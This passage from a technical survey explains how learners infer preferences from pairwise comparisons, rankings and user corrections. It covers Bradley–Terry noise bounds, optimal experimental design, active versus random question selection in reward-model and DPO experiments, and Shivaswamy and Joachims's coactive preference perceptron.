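Ge and colleagues prove that no learner can predict comparisons efficiently for every source of pairs if the chance of a mistake rises smoothly to one half as the two options become equally good, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A learner is efficient if the number of comparisons it needs grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and d.

The proof uses a source that offers the same pair every time. The options are so close that the user picks the better one with probability at most 1/2 + e^(−1/ε). To find out which is better, the learner has to detect this small difference from 1/2, which takes at least on the order of e^(1/ε) answers. For ε = 0.05, e^(1/ε) is about 485 million. The source could also offer an even closer pair, which would require more answers.

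The result depends on scoring each prediction against the option that is truly better, even in a near-tie. Suppose coffee's weight is 0.5001, so coffee beats bread and fruit by 0.0002. At β = 10, the learner needs about 2.7 million answers to be 95% sure of identifying the better option. Until then, every prediction may be wrong by this measure, because the source presents only this pair. But a wrong proposal loses the user only 0.0002, and no one could predict their actual choices much better than chance. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of naming the better option in every near-tie, but it doesn't determine whether a learner can make good proposals.

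Ge and colleagues also show that if the features are spread out enough that only a small share of pairs are near-ties, existing algorithms for noisy half-spaces can predict the better option using a number of comparisons polynomial in d and 1/ε. This result covers both the Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which has normally distributed noise.

### Asking the same question many times

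The halving procedure for error-free answers needs a correct answer to each question, so Ge and colleagues' noisy algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. It stops searching along an axis when neither answer has a clear majority, because a close vote means that the cut already passes near the true weights.

The repetitions are expensive because halving leads to ever closer questions. Near the end of the search, the user's utilities for the two options differ by about ε/√(d−1). The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so for β = 1 the share of correct answers exceeds one half by only ε/(4√(d−1)). Detecting a lead of that size takes on the order of

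16(d − 1) / ε²

answers. For ten features and ε = 0.01, this is 1.4 million answers to a single question.

The algorithm also has to ask roughly 65 different questions. Ge and colleagues state that the total number of answers is of order ln(1/δ)/(p₀ − 1/2)², where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer near the boundary. Their proof multiplies the repetitions by the number of halvings, but the stated total omits this factor. Including it gives about 94 million answers. A learner could avoid many of these by moving on from a question once one option had a clear lead, because the early questions are usually easy.

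Ge and colleagues also conclude that their active method needs far fewer answers than passive fitting under Bradley–Terry noise. Their bounds don't support this. They say the number of comparisons passive fitting needs grows with 1/ε, but if the error falls with the square root of d/n, that number grows with d/ε². That is 100,000 comparisons if the pairs vary in every direction, compared with 1.4 million for one question near the boundary. Choosing pairs still has one clear advantage, because the learner can make sure they cover every direction.

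Majority voting discards most of the information in the user's answers. Consider the choice between a unit of coffee and 0.53125 of a unit of each good, which our user at β = 10 gets wrong 47% of the time. The learner has to ask about 860 times for the majority to be right with 95% probability, and it then learns only that coffee's weight is below 0.531. If it fitted the weights to the same 860 answers by maximum likelihood, it would know coffee's weight with a standard error of 0.007. Both calculations assume that the answers are independent, but a real user would remember the question and might repeat their first answer even if it was a mistake.

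Other kinds of noise can require fewer answers. If the user were wrong 10% of the time on every question, however close, asking each of the 65 questions 23 times would be enough for all the majority answers to be right with 95% probability. That is about 1,500 answers, and halving ε would still add only nine questions to the 65. The Bradley–Terry user is harder to learn from because they make the most mistakes on the questions that the halving strategy relies on.

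### How much one answer is worth

To compare questions, we can measure how strongly the probability of an answer depends on the weights. Let y be 1 if the user picks a and 0 if they pick b, and let p be the probability that they pick a. When the weights change, the logarithm of the answer's probability changes at the rate β(y − p)z. At the true weights this rate is zero on average, and its variance is

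β² p(1 − p) zzᵀ

where zzᵀ is the outer product, the table whose entry in row i and column j is zᵢzⱼ. Statisticians call this variance the Fisher information. The information from separate answers adds up, and with many answers the inverse of the total gives the variances of the maximum-likelihood estimate.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 1/4, when the user is indifferent, and is close to zero when the answer is obvious. The outer product grows with the square of the difference between the options. The best question therefore offers two options that differ a lot but that the user values almost equally. The table shows this for questions about coffee's weight, with β = 10.

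| Question | Chance of a mistake | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of coffee, or a unit each of bread and fruit | 40% | 104 |
| Half a unit of coffee, or half a unit each of bread and fruit | 45% | 404 |
| A unit of coffee, or 0.52 of each good | 50% | 400 |
| A unit of coffee, or 0.2 of each good | 4% | 2,660 |
| A unit of coffee, or nothing | 0.5% | 18,300 |

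The first two questions involve the same trade-off, but doubling the amounts makes each answer almost four times as informative.

The formula also limits what any choice of questions can achieve. If no two options differ by more than a length R, each answer adds at most β²R²/4 to the total information, summed over all directions. The learner has d − 1 unknown weights and does best by spreading the information evenly among them. By the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits the precision of any unbiased estimate, it then needs at least

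n ≥ 4(d − 1)² / (β²R²ε²)

answers for a typical error of ε. For ten features between 0 and 1, R² is at most 10, so with β = 1 and ε = 0.01 the minimum is 324,000 answers. The passive figure of 100,000 was lower only because it left out the constants.

So when the user makes Bradley–Terry mistakes and the options are bounded, the number of answers needed to recover the weights grows with 1/ε², whichever pairs the learner asks about. With error-free halving, the growth was only logarithmic. Baskets ten times the size would cut the number of answers by a factor of 100, but this assumes that the user weighs up thirty loaves as carefully as three.

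### Planning a whole set of questions

Choosing questions can still reduce the number of answers needed by a large constant factor. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues) gives an example that fits our goods. A pool has 100 pairs, of which 99 offer coffee or fruit and one offers bread or fruit. If a learner draws 1,000 questions at random, only about ten will involve bread, so its estimate of bread's value will be poor.

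An experimental design sets the share πᵢ of the questions that goes to each pair i. If we ignore the factor p(1 − p), which depends on the unknown weights, the information is proportional to V = Σ πᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z over the pairs in the pool, which is proportional to the variance of the least certain estimate of a utility difference.

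Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that these two aims lead to the same design, and that the worst variance under that design equals the number of unknowns. The example has two unknowns, the leads of coffee and bread over fruit, and the best design asks half the questions about each. The worst variance (per answer, in units where V is the information) is 2, compared with 100 for random questions, so the learner needs one-fiftieth as many answers to reach the same worst-case precision.

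Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem to questions that ask the user to rank a whole list. They also show that the best design never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different questions, which is 55 for ten features, even if the pool contains millions.

Because this design doesn't depend on the answers, the learner can plan every question in advance and send them to many people at once. It can also choose one question at a time. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking next about the pair whose feature difference the earlier questions cover least. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use an intermediate method for comparing sequences of an agent's actions. Their learner collects a batch of pairs, picks the most informative ones with a greedy version of optimal design, and gets the answers in parallel before updating its estimate.

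### Asking where the answer is still in doubt

Zhao and Jun object that these designs account for how uncertain each utility difference is, but not for whether that uncertainty matters. In their problem, the learner has to name the better option in every pair from a fixed pool. If coffee's utility is known to exceed fruit's by between 0.1 and 0.5, the learner can stop asking about that pair, even though the interval is wide.

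In the example, at β = 10, our user picks coffee over fruit 97% of the time and bread over fruit 77% of the time. An answer about coffee and fruit is so predictable that it carries only about a sixth as much information as one about bread and fruit. To estimate both leads equally precisely, a learner that accounts for this will use 85% of its questions on coffee and fruit, even though the winner of that pair is obvious.

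Zhao and Jun instead divide the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its lead. Their design minimises, over all ways of dividing up the questions, the largest value of

(variance of the estimated lead, per answer) / (true lead)²

and they call the minimum ρ*. In the example, this design spends 42% of the questions on coffee and fruit and 58% on bread and fruit. It settles both pairs with about a quarter as many answers as the 85% design.

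The learner doesn't know the true leads, so the algorithm estimates them in rounds. After a warm-up with a G-optimal design, it computes the best design for the pairs still undecided, asks those questions, refits the weights and drops every pair whose estimated lead is clearly different from zero. Each round estimates the leads twice as precisely as the last. Finally, the algorithm asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the weights to the new answers, because its error bound holds only if the questions were chosen independently of the answers used in the fit.

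The resulting guarantee is instance-dependent, meaning that its bound on the number of answers is larger for harder pools. The main term is ρ* times logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun also prove that any method that works for all Bradley–Terry users needs at least about 8κρ* ln(1/(2.4δ)) answers, where κ is p(1 − p) for the most lopsided pair. For our user, κ is about 0.03 and 8κ is about 0.25, so the main term is within a factor of about four of this lower bound, ignoring logarithms and constants.

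The full guarantee is much less impressive for small problems. The warm-up also depends on κ, which the learner has to know in advance, and its constants are large. For the two kinds of pair in the example and δ = 0.05, the warm-up takes about 565,000 questions, while the lower bound is four. The theory is more useful for choosing which pairs to ask about than for predicting how many questions a real system will need.

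Zhao and Jun's second method is simpler and needs no such warm-up. The learner keeps a confidence interval for the lead in each pair and queries the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. Suppose it estimates that coffee leads fruit by 0.30 ± 0.20 and bread leads fruit by 0.08 ± 0.12. It queries bread and fruit because only that interval includes zero, even though the interval for coffee and fruit is wider.

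They compare this rule with a G-optimal one on d separate pairs, where the lead is ε in one pair and 1 in the others. The G-optimal rule needs on the order of d/ε² answers because it measures every lead as precisely as the smallest one requires. The new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For ten pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 110 answers instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This strategy uses most of the questions on near-ties, where a mistake matters least to the user. If the pool contains a pair with a lead of 0.0002, the learner will ask millions of questions about it. A learner that only has to make good proposals can ignore most near-ties. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies such a learner. In each round, the learner faces a new situation and picks two actions. It can ask an expert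 to compare them or act without asking.

The AURORA algorithm keeps every preference function that is still plausible given the answers so far and lists the actions that are best according to at least one of them. If the list has more than one action, the learner asks the user to compare actions on it. If the list has only one, the learner takes that action without asking. For instance, if the shop has only coffee and fruit left and every plausible function ranks coffee first, the learner chooses coffee.

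With constants, logarithms and the number of actions left out, the number of queries and the regret over T rounds are at most of the order of

queries: min(T, d²/Δ²)   regret: min(√T, d/Δ)

Here Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and any other action in any situation, and the learner doesn't need to know it. The eluder dimension d is roughly the number of situations whose outcomes a learner could fail to predict from the earlier ones. For linear utility, it is close to the number of features. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.2, the learner asks roughly 2,500 questions in 100,000 rounds and has a regret of about 50. If Δ is 0.01, the first bound allows a question in every round.

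Only ties for first place make learning harder for AURORA, Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, while Zhao and Jun's learner also has to determine which of two inferior options is better. Zhao and Jun defend this stricter goal by arguing that a reward model for a language model should do more than pick a winner. A model that identifies the best of three responses but confuses the other two has no loss by the usual measure, but it has learned only part of what people prefer. That argument is convincing when training uses the whole ranking. For a system that makes one recommendation at a time, AURORA's rule is better because it doesn't spend the user's answers on ranking inferior options.

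### Choosing from a menu and ranking it

A learner can also show the user more than two options. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry. Each option has a score e^(βu), and the user picks it with probability equal to its share of the menu's total score. When offered one unit of coffee, bread or fruit, our user picks coffee 87% of the time, bread 10% and fruit 3%. To rank the options, the user repeatedly picks a favourite from those that remain.

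A choice from ten options is generally worth less than nine pairwise comparisons, even though the winner beats nine others. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) studies a learner that looks for a nearly best item among n items, each with its own unknown utility. With menus of k items, the learner needs on the order of (n/ε²) ln(1/δ) choices in the worst case, whatever k is, where ε is the error tolerance and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Saha and Gopalan explain that a bigger menu tests more items at once but also makes it harder for any one of them to win.

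The information in a choice shows the same effect. If k options are equally good and β = 1, the information in one choice, summed over the options, is 1 − 1/k. A comparison of two options gives 0.5, a choice from ten gives 0.9, and even a choice from a thousand gives less than two comparisons.

Larger menus reduce the number of questions needed when one item scores much higher than the rest. In *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Saha and Gopalan (2019) give a bound for menus of k items whose leading factor is the sum of the k highest scores divided by k, with the best item's score set to 1. If every other item scores 0.01, this factor is 0.51 for pairs and 0.11 for menus of ten, so the learner needs less than a quarter as many questions with menus of ten. If every other item scores 0.99, the factor is almost 1 for both menu sizes, and the larger menu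 saves almost no questions.

Rankings are more informative. Saha and Gopalan find that having the user rank their top m items reduces the number of questions by a factor of m. A full ranking of ten equally good options contains about 7.1 units of information, as much as 14 separate comparisons. However, the user has to make about 22 comparisons in their head to sort ten options.

Developers of language models often split each ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model as if the user had compared each pair separately. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, but by the same calculation it is worth only about 3.8 independent comparisons. The pairs are not independent because, under the Plackett–Luce model, ranking the responses is equivalent to drawing one random score for each and sorting by score. An unlucky draw for one response therefore affects all three pairs that contain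 it.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the split data still lead to the right weights as the number of rankings grows. Fitting the full Plackett–Luce likelihood gives a smaller error in the long run. For a limited number of rankings of K options, their error bound is worse for the full likelihood by a factor of K², but they attribute this to a loose proof. They analyze only short rankings because people struggle to compare many options at once, and they cite a recommendation to ask people to rank no more than seven.

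## Experiments comparing chosen questions with random ones

Most of the bounds so far describe worst cases or leave out constants, so a designer can't use them to work out how many questions a learner would save in practice. To measure the saving, researchers run the same learner twice, once with questions it chooses and once with questions drawn at random from the same pool. The random questions stand in for passive learning but make it look somewhat better than it is, because a random draw from a varied pool will include some informative pairs, whereas observing purchases in a shop with fixed prices may never produce one.

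### Simulated control tasks

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested five learners on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking on two legs or twirling a pen. Each question asked which of two short stretches of movement was better. A program answered according to the task's true reward and the Bradley–Terry model, and 5 to 15% of its answers were wrong. Each learner started with eight answers and could ask 60 more questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. Zhou and Biyik repeated this experiment with 12 random seeds.

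The learners all picked the question with the largest expected information gain. This is how uncertain the learner is about the answer, minus how uncertain it would be, on average, if it knew the utility function. Suppose two utility functions are equally plausible. If a user with either one would pick each option half the time, the answer is unpredictable but the gain is zero. If a user with one function would pick the first option 90% of the time and a user with the other would pick it 10% of the time, the answer is just as unpredictable, but the gain is 0.53 bits.

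The utility function was a small neural network, and the learners differed in how they estimated their uncertainty about its parameters. One, for example, trained an ensemble of five networks and measured how much they disagreed. Zhou and Biyik's method used an extended Kalman filter to update a normal distribution over 200 combinations of the parameters after each answer. Each learner's score was the log-likelihood it gave to held-out answers, averaged over the whole run and normalised.

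| How the learner estimates uncertainty | Score with chosen questions minus score with random ones | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The Kalman filter was one of the two best learners, but it gained almost nothing from choosing its questions. With chosen questions it scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so by subtraction it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble even when its own questions were random. In this study, a better estimate of uncertainty raised the score more than better questions did. The rule for choosing questions also mattered. The two best learners did no better than with random questions when they asked about the pairs with the most uncertain answers or the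 pairs on which the sampled networks disagreed most.

Zhou and Biyik also tested the five learners on comparisons collected from many people, with five seeds. None did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that this is because the people wanted different things, which a learner built for one person's preferences can't represent. They didn't test the learners on a single person's answers, so the cause could also be that people's mistakes don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

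In a last test, also with five seeds, they trained a controller on each learned utility function, again using the program's answers. The controllers performed about equally well, although the utility functions differed greatly in how well they had predicted held-out answers. This is partly because, when the recorded movements come from an expert, the training method largely copies them regardless of the utility function.

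### People's choices between two replies

Zhao and Jun did find a gain over random questions when people supplied the answers. They tested their simpler rule, which selects the pair whose confidence interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. The pairs came from Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset, in which people compared two replies to the same prompt. A language model with fixed parameters turned each reply into features, and the learner fitted a linear utility function to those features. It asked questions in batches of 50 and then predicted people's choices on held-out pairs.

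Over 50 runs with different splits of the data, the rule consistently predicted better than random selection and four other rules. Zhao and Jun plot accuracy as a curve but don't report how many labels the rule saves. Of the older rules, D-optimal design did well at first and then stopped improving, because it made no use of the answers. Asking about the pairs with the smallest estimated lead started slowly, presumably because the early estimates were too poor to show which pairs were close, but caught up later.

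They then had each learned utility function pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. Their rule scored higher than all five others at each of three budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. They report each lead as a percentage of the other rule's gain over picking a reply at random. If the other rule raised the average score by 0.10 and theirs by 0.12, they would report a 20% improvement.

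A test with simulated answers shows how choosing can backfire. Of 100 pairs, 60 were easy and 40 were near-ties that all involved the same trade-off. A learner that always asked about the smallest estimated lead spent its questions on those 40 and learned little about the other trade-offs. After 20,000 answers, it had settled far fewer pairs than a learner with random questions. (A pair counted as settled when the learner's own estimate of its uncertainty was smaller than the estimated lead, so this measures confidence, not accuracy.)

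### Fine-tuning language models

The largest savings in recent work come from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 open models from 12 families reply to each of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two replies and a language model judged them. They used the resulting pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model and to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement in benchmark scores over the starting model. They treat differences below 0.008 for fine-tuning and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

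| Rule for picking two replies | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: the most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two replies likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS: one reply likely to be the best, one likely to be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: the largest gap that is still plausible | 0.120 | 0.339 |
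| DeltaQwen: always the same large and small model, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either of the two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, gave a better model than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. The two older rules in the table did worse than random selection. These results may not contradict the theory that the best questions are those the user finds hard to answer, because fine-tuning has a different goal. The fine-tuning method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, so it works best when one reply is good and the other is bad, even if the judge's answer is easy to predict.

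DeltaQwen is the clearest evidence for this. It pairs a reply from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's reply is better. It involves no questions, yet it produced the best fine-tuned model. Much of the saving in fine-tuning therefore has little to do with learning what the judge prefers. Training the reward model is closer to that goal, but the saving there was smaller. Melikidze and colleagues needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match the full dataset, a saving of about a third.

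Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, report a null result. They also fine-tuned models with DPO, but drew the pairs from new replies that each model generated as it learned. They selected the prompts on which the model's replies varied most, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in quality. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, using reward models or versions of GPT-5 as the judge and three seeds per setting.

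With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, the three models trained on random pairs beat their starting versions 86%, 85% and 69% of the time. With chosen pairs, the figures were 79%, 66% and 65%. When a strong reward model was the judge, the results were roughly equal. Choosing pairs also took 20 times as long per training cycle, 181 seconds instead of 9. But with weak judges, some of the runs with random pairs lost much of their general ability, and choosing pairs mostly prevented this.

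Both studies favoured pairs with a large predicted gap, but only one found a saving, probably in large part because their pools of replies differed. Replies from 30 models of very different sizes include many pairs with a real gap in quality. Replies from one model are much more alike, and the largest predicted gaps among them may be mostly prediction errors. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so another might have done better on the same replies.

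### Robots that watch first and ask later

The information-gain rule that Zhou and Biyik used comes from earlier research on robots. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues built a learner that generated pairs of movements and asked a person which they preferred. It kept a probability distribution over the weights and chose questions by volume removal. Each answer reduced the probability of a weight vector in proportion to how unlikely a user with those weights was to give that answer. The learner asked the question that was guaranteed to remove the most probability, whichever answer the person gave.

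In the example with two plausible utility functions, volume removal rates a useful question and a useless one equally, because both remove exactly half of the probability. Either user would answer the useless one at random. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. A learner that tries to halve the range may ask whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, which nobody can answer. Information gain avoids such questions because it subtracts the uncertainty that comes from the user.

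The same paper combines passive and active learning. First, a person demonstrates the task a few times, for example by guiding a robot arm. The learner starts from a prior P(w) over the weights and updates it to

b₀(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(β_D w·Φ)

where Φ is the sum of the features of all the demonstrations and β_D measures how closely the demonstrations follow the person's preferences. Weights that give the demonstrated movements a high reward become more probable. The learner then asks comparison questions chosen by information gain and updates the distribution after each answer. It stops when the expected value of another answer is less than the cost of getting it.

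Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields the most information. The robot doesn't influence what the person demonstrates, so waiting doesn't improve a demonstration, but waiting does let the learner choose questions about whatever the demonstrations left uncertain. Questions can also correct demonstrations that don't match what the person wants. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves.

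The method was tested in simulation and in two user studies with a robot arm. It learned more efficiently than methods that used only one source of data or used the sources in a different order, and the participants preferred it.

Developers often train neural networks on demonstrations and then fine-tune them on comparisons, but the networks may forget what they learned from the demonstrations. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) train on both throughout. Their method clearly beat the two-stage one in four simulated tasks with 16 seeds and simulated feedback. Some of the gain may come from extra information, because their method also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the two-stage method can't use.

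This is consistent with the result about the order, which concerns when to collect the data. A learner that updates a probability distribution with Bayes' rule keeps what it learned from the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues also compared mixes of feedback and found that no mix was clearly best. Demonstrations alone did best in two of the four tasks, demonstrations with comparisons in another, and a mix that included examples of failure in the fourth.

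### Why the savings differ

Choosing questions helps most when the pool contains many redundant pairs and a few informative ones, as in the earlier pool where only one pair in 100 involved bread. It doesn't help if every pair is about equally informative. The size of the pool matters for the same reason. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) compares 256,000 items selected from a pool of over a million with 256,000 random ones, and the selected items gave consistently better results. Its labels mark whether steps of reasoning are correct, not what someone prefers, but a large pool should have a similar effect for preferences.

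Choosing questions well also depends on a good estimate of the learner's uncertainty. The dropout learner in Zhou and Biyik's study shows how a learner with a poor estimate can lose the benefit of choosing. The problem is worst at the start. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) cites benchmarks in which random questions beat well-known selection rules when the learner started with no labels and could ask only a few questions. Even a good estimate doesn't guarantee that choosing saves many questions, since the Kalman filter learned nearly as much from random ones.

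Large batches reduce the gain because the learner can't react to any answer until it has the whole batch. If it takes the 50 pairs with the highest scores, it may ask 50 versions of the same question. Smaller batches avoid this but require more computation. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, choosing questions increased the running time of the Kalman filter by about a fifth and that of Markov chain Monte Carlo by over a third, from 9.5 hours to 13.

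Finally, the user's answers become less reliable as the options get closer. A simulated user makes the kind of mistakes that the learner's model assumes, so the learner can weight each answer correctly. With real people, a rule that favors close pairs may collect noisier answers than the model predicts. But Zhao and Jun found that a rule can focus on uncertain pairs and still beat random selection with human answers.

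### How to judge a claimed saving

A reader who wants to know whether a selection rule really saves questions can check five things.

1. Did both learners have the same pool, starting labels, model and training method? *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares active and passive sampling on ratings of coffees and of text completions. It measures distortion for the worst-served group, where 1 is perfect. Active sampling reduced it from 1.091 to 1.080 for the coffees and from 1.099 to 1.070 for the completions. But the two learners also normalised their scores differently, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the choice of pairs.

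2. Did the researchers repeat the random baseline with several seeds? *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), which covers similar methods in ecology, reports that the performance of random sampling varied by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings. One unlucky random run can make any rule look good. In one of Oh and colleagues' settings, the win rate with random pairs averaged 74% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

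3. Does the rule win at the same budget, and at which budgets? If a learner reaches 80% accuracy after 300 chosen questions or 400 random ones, it needs 75% as many questions. The ratio may be different at 70% or 85%, so researchers should fix the target in advance or compare the areas under the whole curves. In the coffee data, for instance, active sampling was ahead at the end but not consistently ahead early on.

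4. Did the researchers test the learner on held-out choices by real people? The test pairs should be a random sample of the choices the learner will face, because pairs picked by the selection rule may be unusually close or unusually easy. A model used as a judge can also be badly wrong. In one run by Oh and colleagues, the fine-tuned model ended up giving empty replies to all 16 prompts they checked, while the judge preferred it to the starting model more than 70% of the time.

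5. How much of the user's time did the rule save? Suppose 100 random questions take 10 seconds each, or 1,000 seconds in total. A selection rule needs only 60 questions, but the options are closer, so each takes 14 seconds to answer, and the user waits 4 seconds for the next one. The total is 1,080 seconds, so the user spends 8% more time to give 40% fewer answers. Zhao and Jun's comparison on human choices does well on the first four checks, but they took the answers from an existing dataset, so they couldn't measure how long people would have needed for the chosen questions.

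## Proposing an option and learning from the user's correction

Users correct a learner's proposals for their own benefit. Someone who dislikes a recommended film looks for another, and someone who gets a clumsy draft of an email rewrites it before sending it. The learner can learn from these corrections without asking any questions. Shivaswamy and Joachims call this coactive learning. The learner can search through thousands of options, too many for the user to look at, and it uses the corrections to learn what the user likes.

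In each round, the learner receives a context, such as a search query or the day's stock, and proposes the option it rates highest. The user accepts it or returns a better one, and the learner updates its weights. So the learner picks one of the two options it learns from, and the user supplies the other.

### How good a correction has to be

Let a_t be the features of the learner's proposal in round t, c_t those of the user's correction and b_t those of the best option available. Shivaswamy and Joachims call corrections α-informative if

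w·c_t − w·a_t ≥ α(w·b_t − w·a_t) − ξ_t

The left side is the utility the user gains from the correction. The number α, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the share of the possible gain that the user is assumed to achieve. When the user who values coffee, bread and fruit at 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18 replaced bread and fruit with coffee and fruit, they gained 0.22 out of a possible 0.34, or 65%.

The slack ξ_t covers any shortfall from that share in round t. Suppose α = 0.5 and the learner proposes bread when coffee is available. A user who returns fruit by mistake loses 0.12 when they should have gained at least 0.11, so the slack is 0.23. If every ξ_t is zero, the corrections are strictly α-informative. Any behaviour fits the definition with enough slack, so the definition measures the quality of the corrections rather than restricting the user. The learner doesn't need to know α or the slacks.

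### The preference perceptron

Shivaswamy and Joachims's basic algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with all its weights at zero. After each round, it adds the features of the correction and subtracts those of the proposal:

ŵ_{t+1} = ŵ_t + c_t − a_t

Suppose the user can have one unit of one good each day. On the first day, the learner's estimates for all three goods are tied, and it happens to propose fruit, which the user values least.

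| Round | Learner's weights (coffee, bread, fruit) | Proposal | User returns | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | Fruit | Bread | 0.34 |
| 2 | (0, 1, −1) | Bread | Coffee | 0.22 |
| 3 | (1, 0, −1) | Coffee | Coffee | 0 |

From the third round on, the learner always proposes coffee and the user has nothing to correct. The total regret stays at 0.56, so the average regret is 0.19 after three rounds and less than 0.006 after a hundred.

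The final weights are poor estimates of the user's. They give fruit a negative weight, so if all the shop's baskets were free, the learner would propose one without fruit. The user would add the fruit, and the weights would become (1, 0, 0). The perceptron fixes an error in its weights only when the error leads to a proposal that the user corrects.

### Why the average regret falls

The proof compares two quantities: the length of the learner's weight vector and how far it points in the direction of the user's weights. The squared length changes in each round according to

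‖ŵ_{t+1}‖² = ‖ŵ_t‖² + 2ŵ_t·(c_t − a_t) + ‖c_t − a_t‖²

The middle term is never positive, because the learner proposed the option that scored highest under its current weights. If every option's feature vector has length at most R, the last term is at most 4R². After T rounds, the learner's weight vector therefore has length at most 2R√T.

Its dot product with the user's weights is the sum of w·c_t − w·a_t over all rounds, which is the total utility the user gained by making corrections. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so this total is at most 2R‖w‖√T. But α-informative corrections gain at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Dividing by αT gives

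average regret ≤ 2R‖w‖/(α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ ξ_t

If the learner kept making equally large mistakes, the total gain from corrections would grow in proportion to T, but the learner's weight vector is too short to allow that.

With R = ‖w‖ = 1, α = 0.5 and no slack, the bound is 4/√T, so the average regret is at most 0.1 after 1,600 rounds, while the most the user can lose in one round is 2. Halving either the allowed regret or α quadruples the number of rounds needed. In the three-good example, where the first correction sets α at 0.35, the bound first falls below the largest possible loss in that example at round 110, although the learner made its last mistake in round 2.

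The bound holds for any sequence of occasions, even if an opponent chooses them. It also doesn't contain the number of features, although R and ‖w‖ may grow as features are added.

### What the lower bound leaves open

No learner can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with a user who meets a new feature in every round. The learner must choose between an option with one unit of the feature and one with minus one unit. Its earlier observations don't help it choose, so for some user every choice is wrong. Each feature has a weight of 1/√T or −1/√T, which keeps the length of w at one, and each mistake gives the user 2/√T less utility than the best option. The user always returns the best option, so α = 1 and the upper bound is also 2/√T.

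This example needs as many features as rounds, so the lower bound doesn't rule out faster learning when the number of features is fixed. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) describes the bound as a result about how regret scales with T. When users always return the best option, some methods keep total regret below a limit that doesn't depend on T.

Learning is also easier if the same few occasions recur, because the learner can propose what the user returned the last time that occasion came up. If the corrections are strictly α-informative, each one reduces the loss to at most 1 − α times its previous value, so the total loss over all repeats of an occasion is at most the first loss divided by α.

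The 2015 paper allows the slack to be negative when the user does better than α requires, so good corrections can make up for bad ones. It also gives a version for users who care about only a few of many features, which multiplies the weights by a factor in each round instead of adding to them. With 1,000 features between 0 and 1, this version's bound on the number of rounds needed is about a twentieth of the perceptron's if the user cares about only one feature, but about 50 times the perceptron's if the user cares equally about all of them.

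A busy service may update its weights only every k rounds. The bound then requires k times as many rounds, but in Shivaswamy and Joachims's experiments the delay did much less harm than that.

### Corrections inferred from clicks

Search users' clicks suggest how they would reorder a list of results if asked. To test this, Shivaswamy and Joachims used recordings of 16 students who each answered ten questions with Google. For each question, the researchers took the first list of results and moved everything the student had clicked on during the search to the top. Five other people judged how relevant the results were.

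The reordered list was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In the other 30% the two scored the same, nearly always because the student clicked only on the top result or on nothing. About a third of the students unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third with the top two swapped. The inferred corrections were accurate in these groups too. A poor list is easier to improve, although good results are harder to find in it.

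The study is small, and the judges rated relevance to questions that mostly had a right answer. It shows that clicks identify useful results, but it provides less evidence about whether they reveal one person's tastes.

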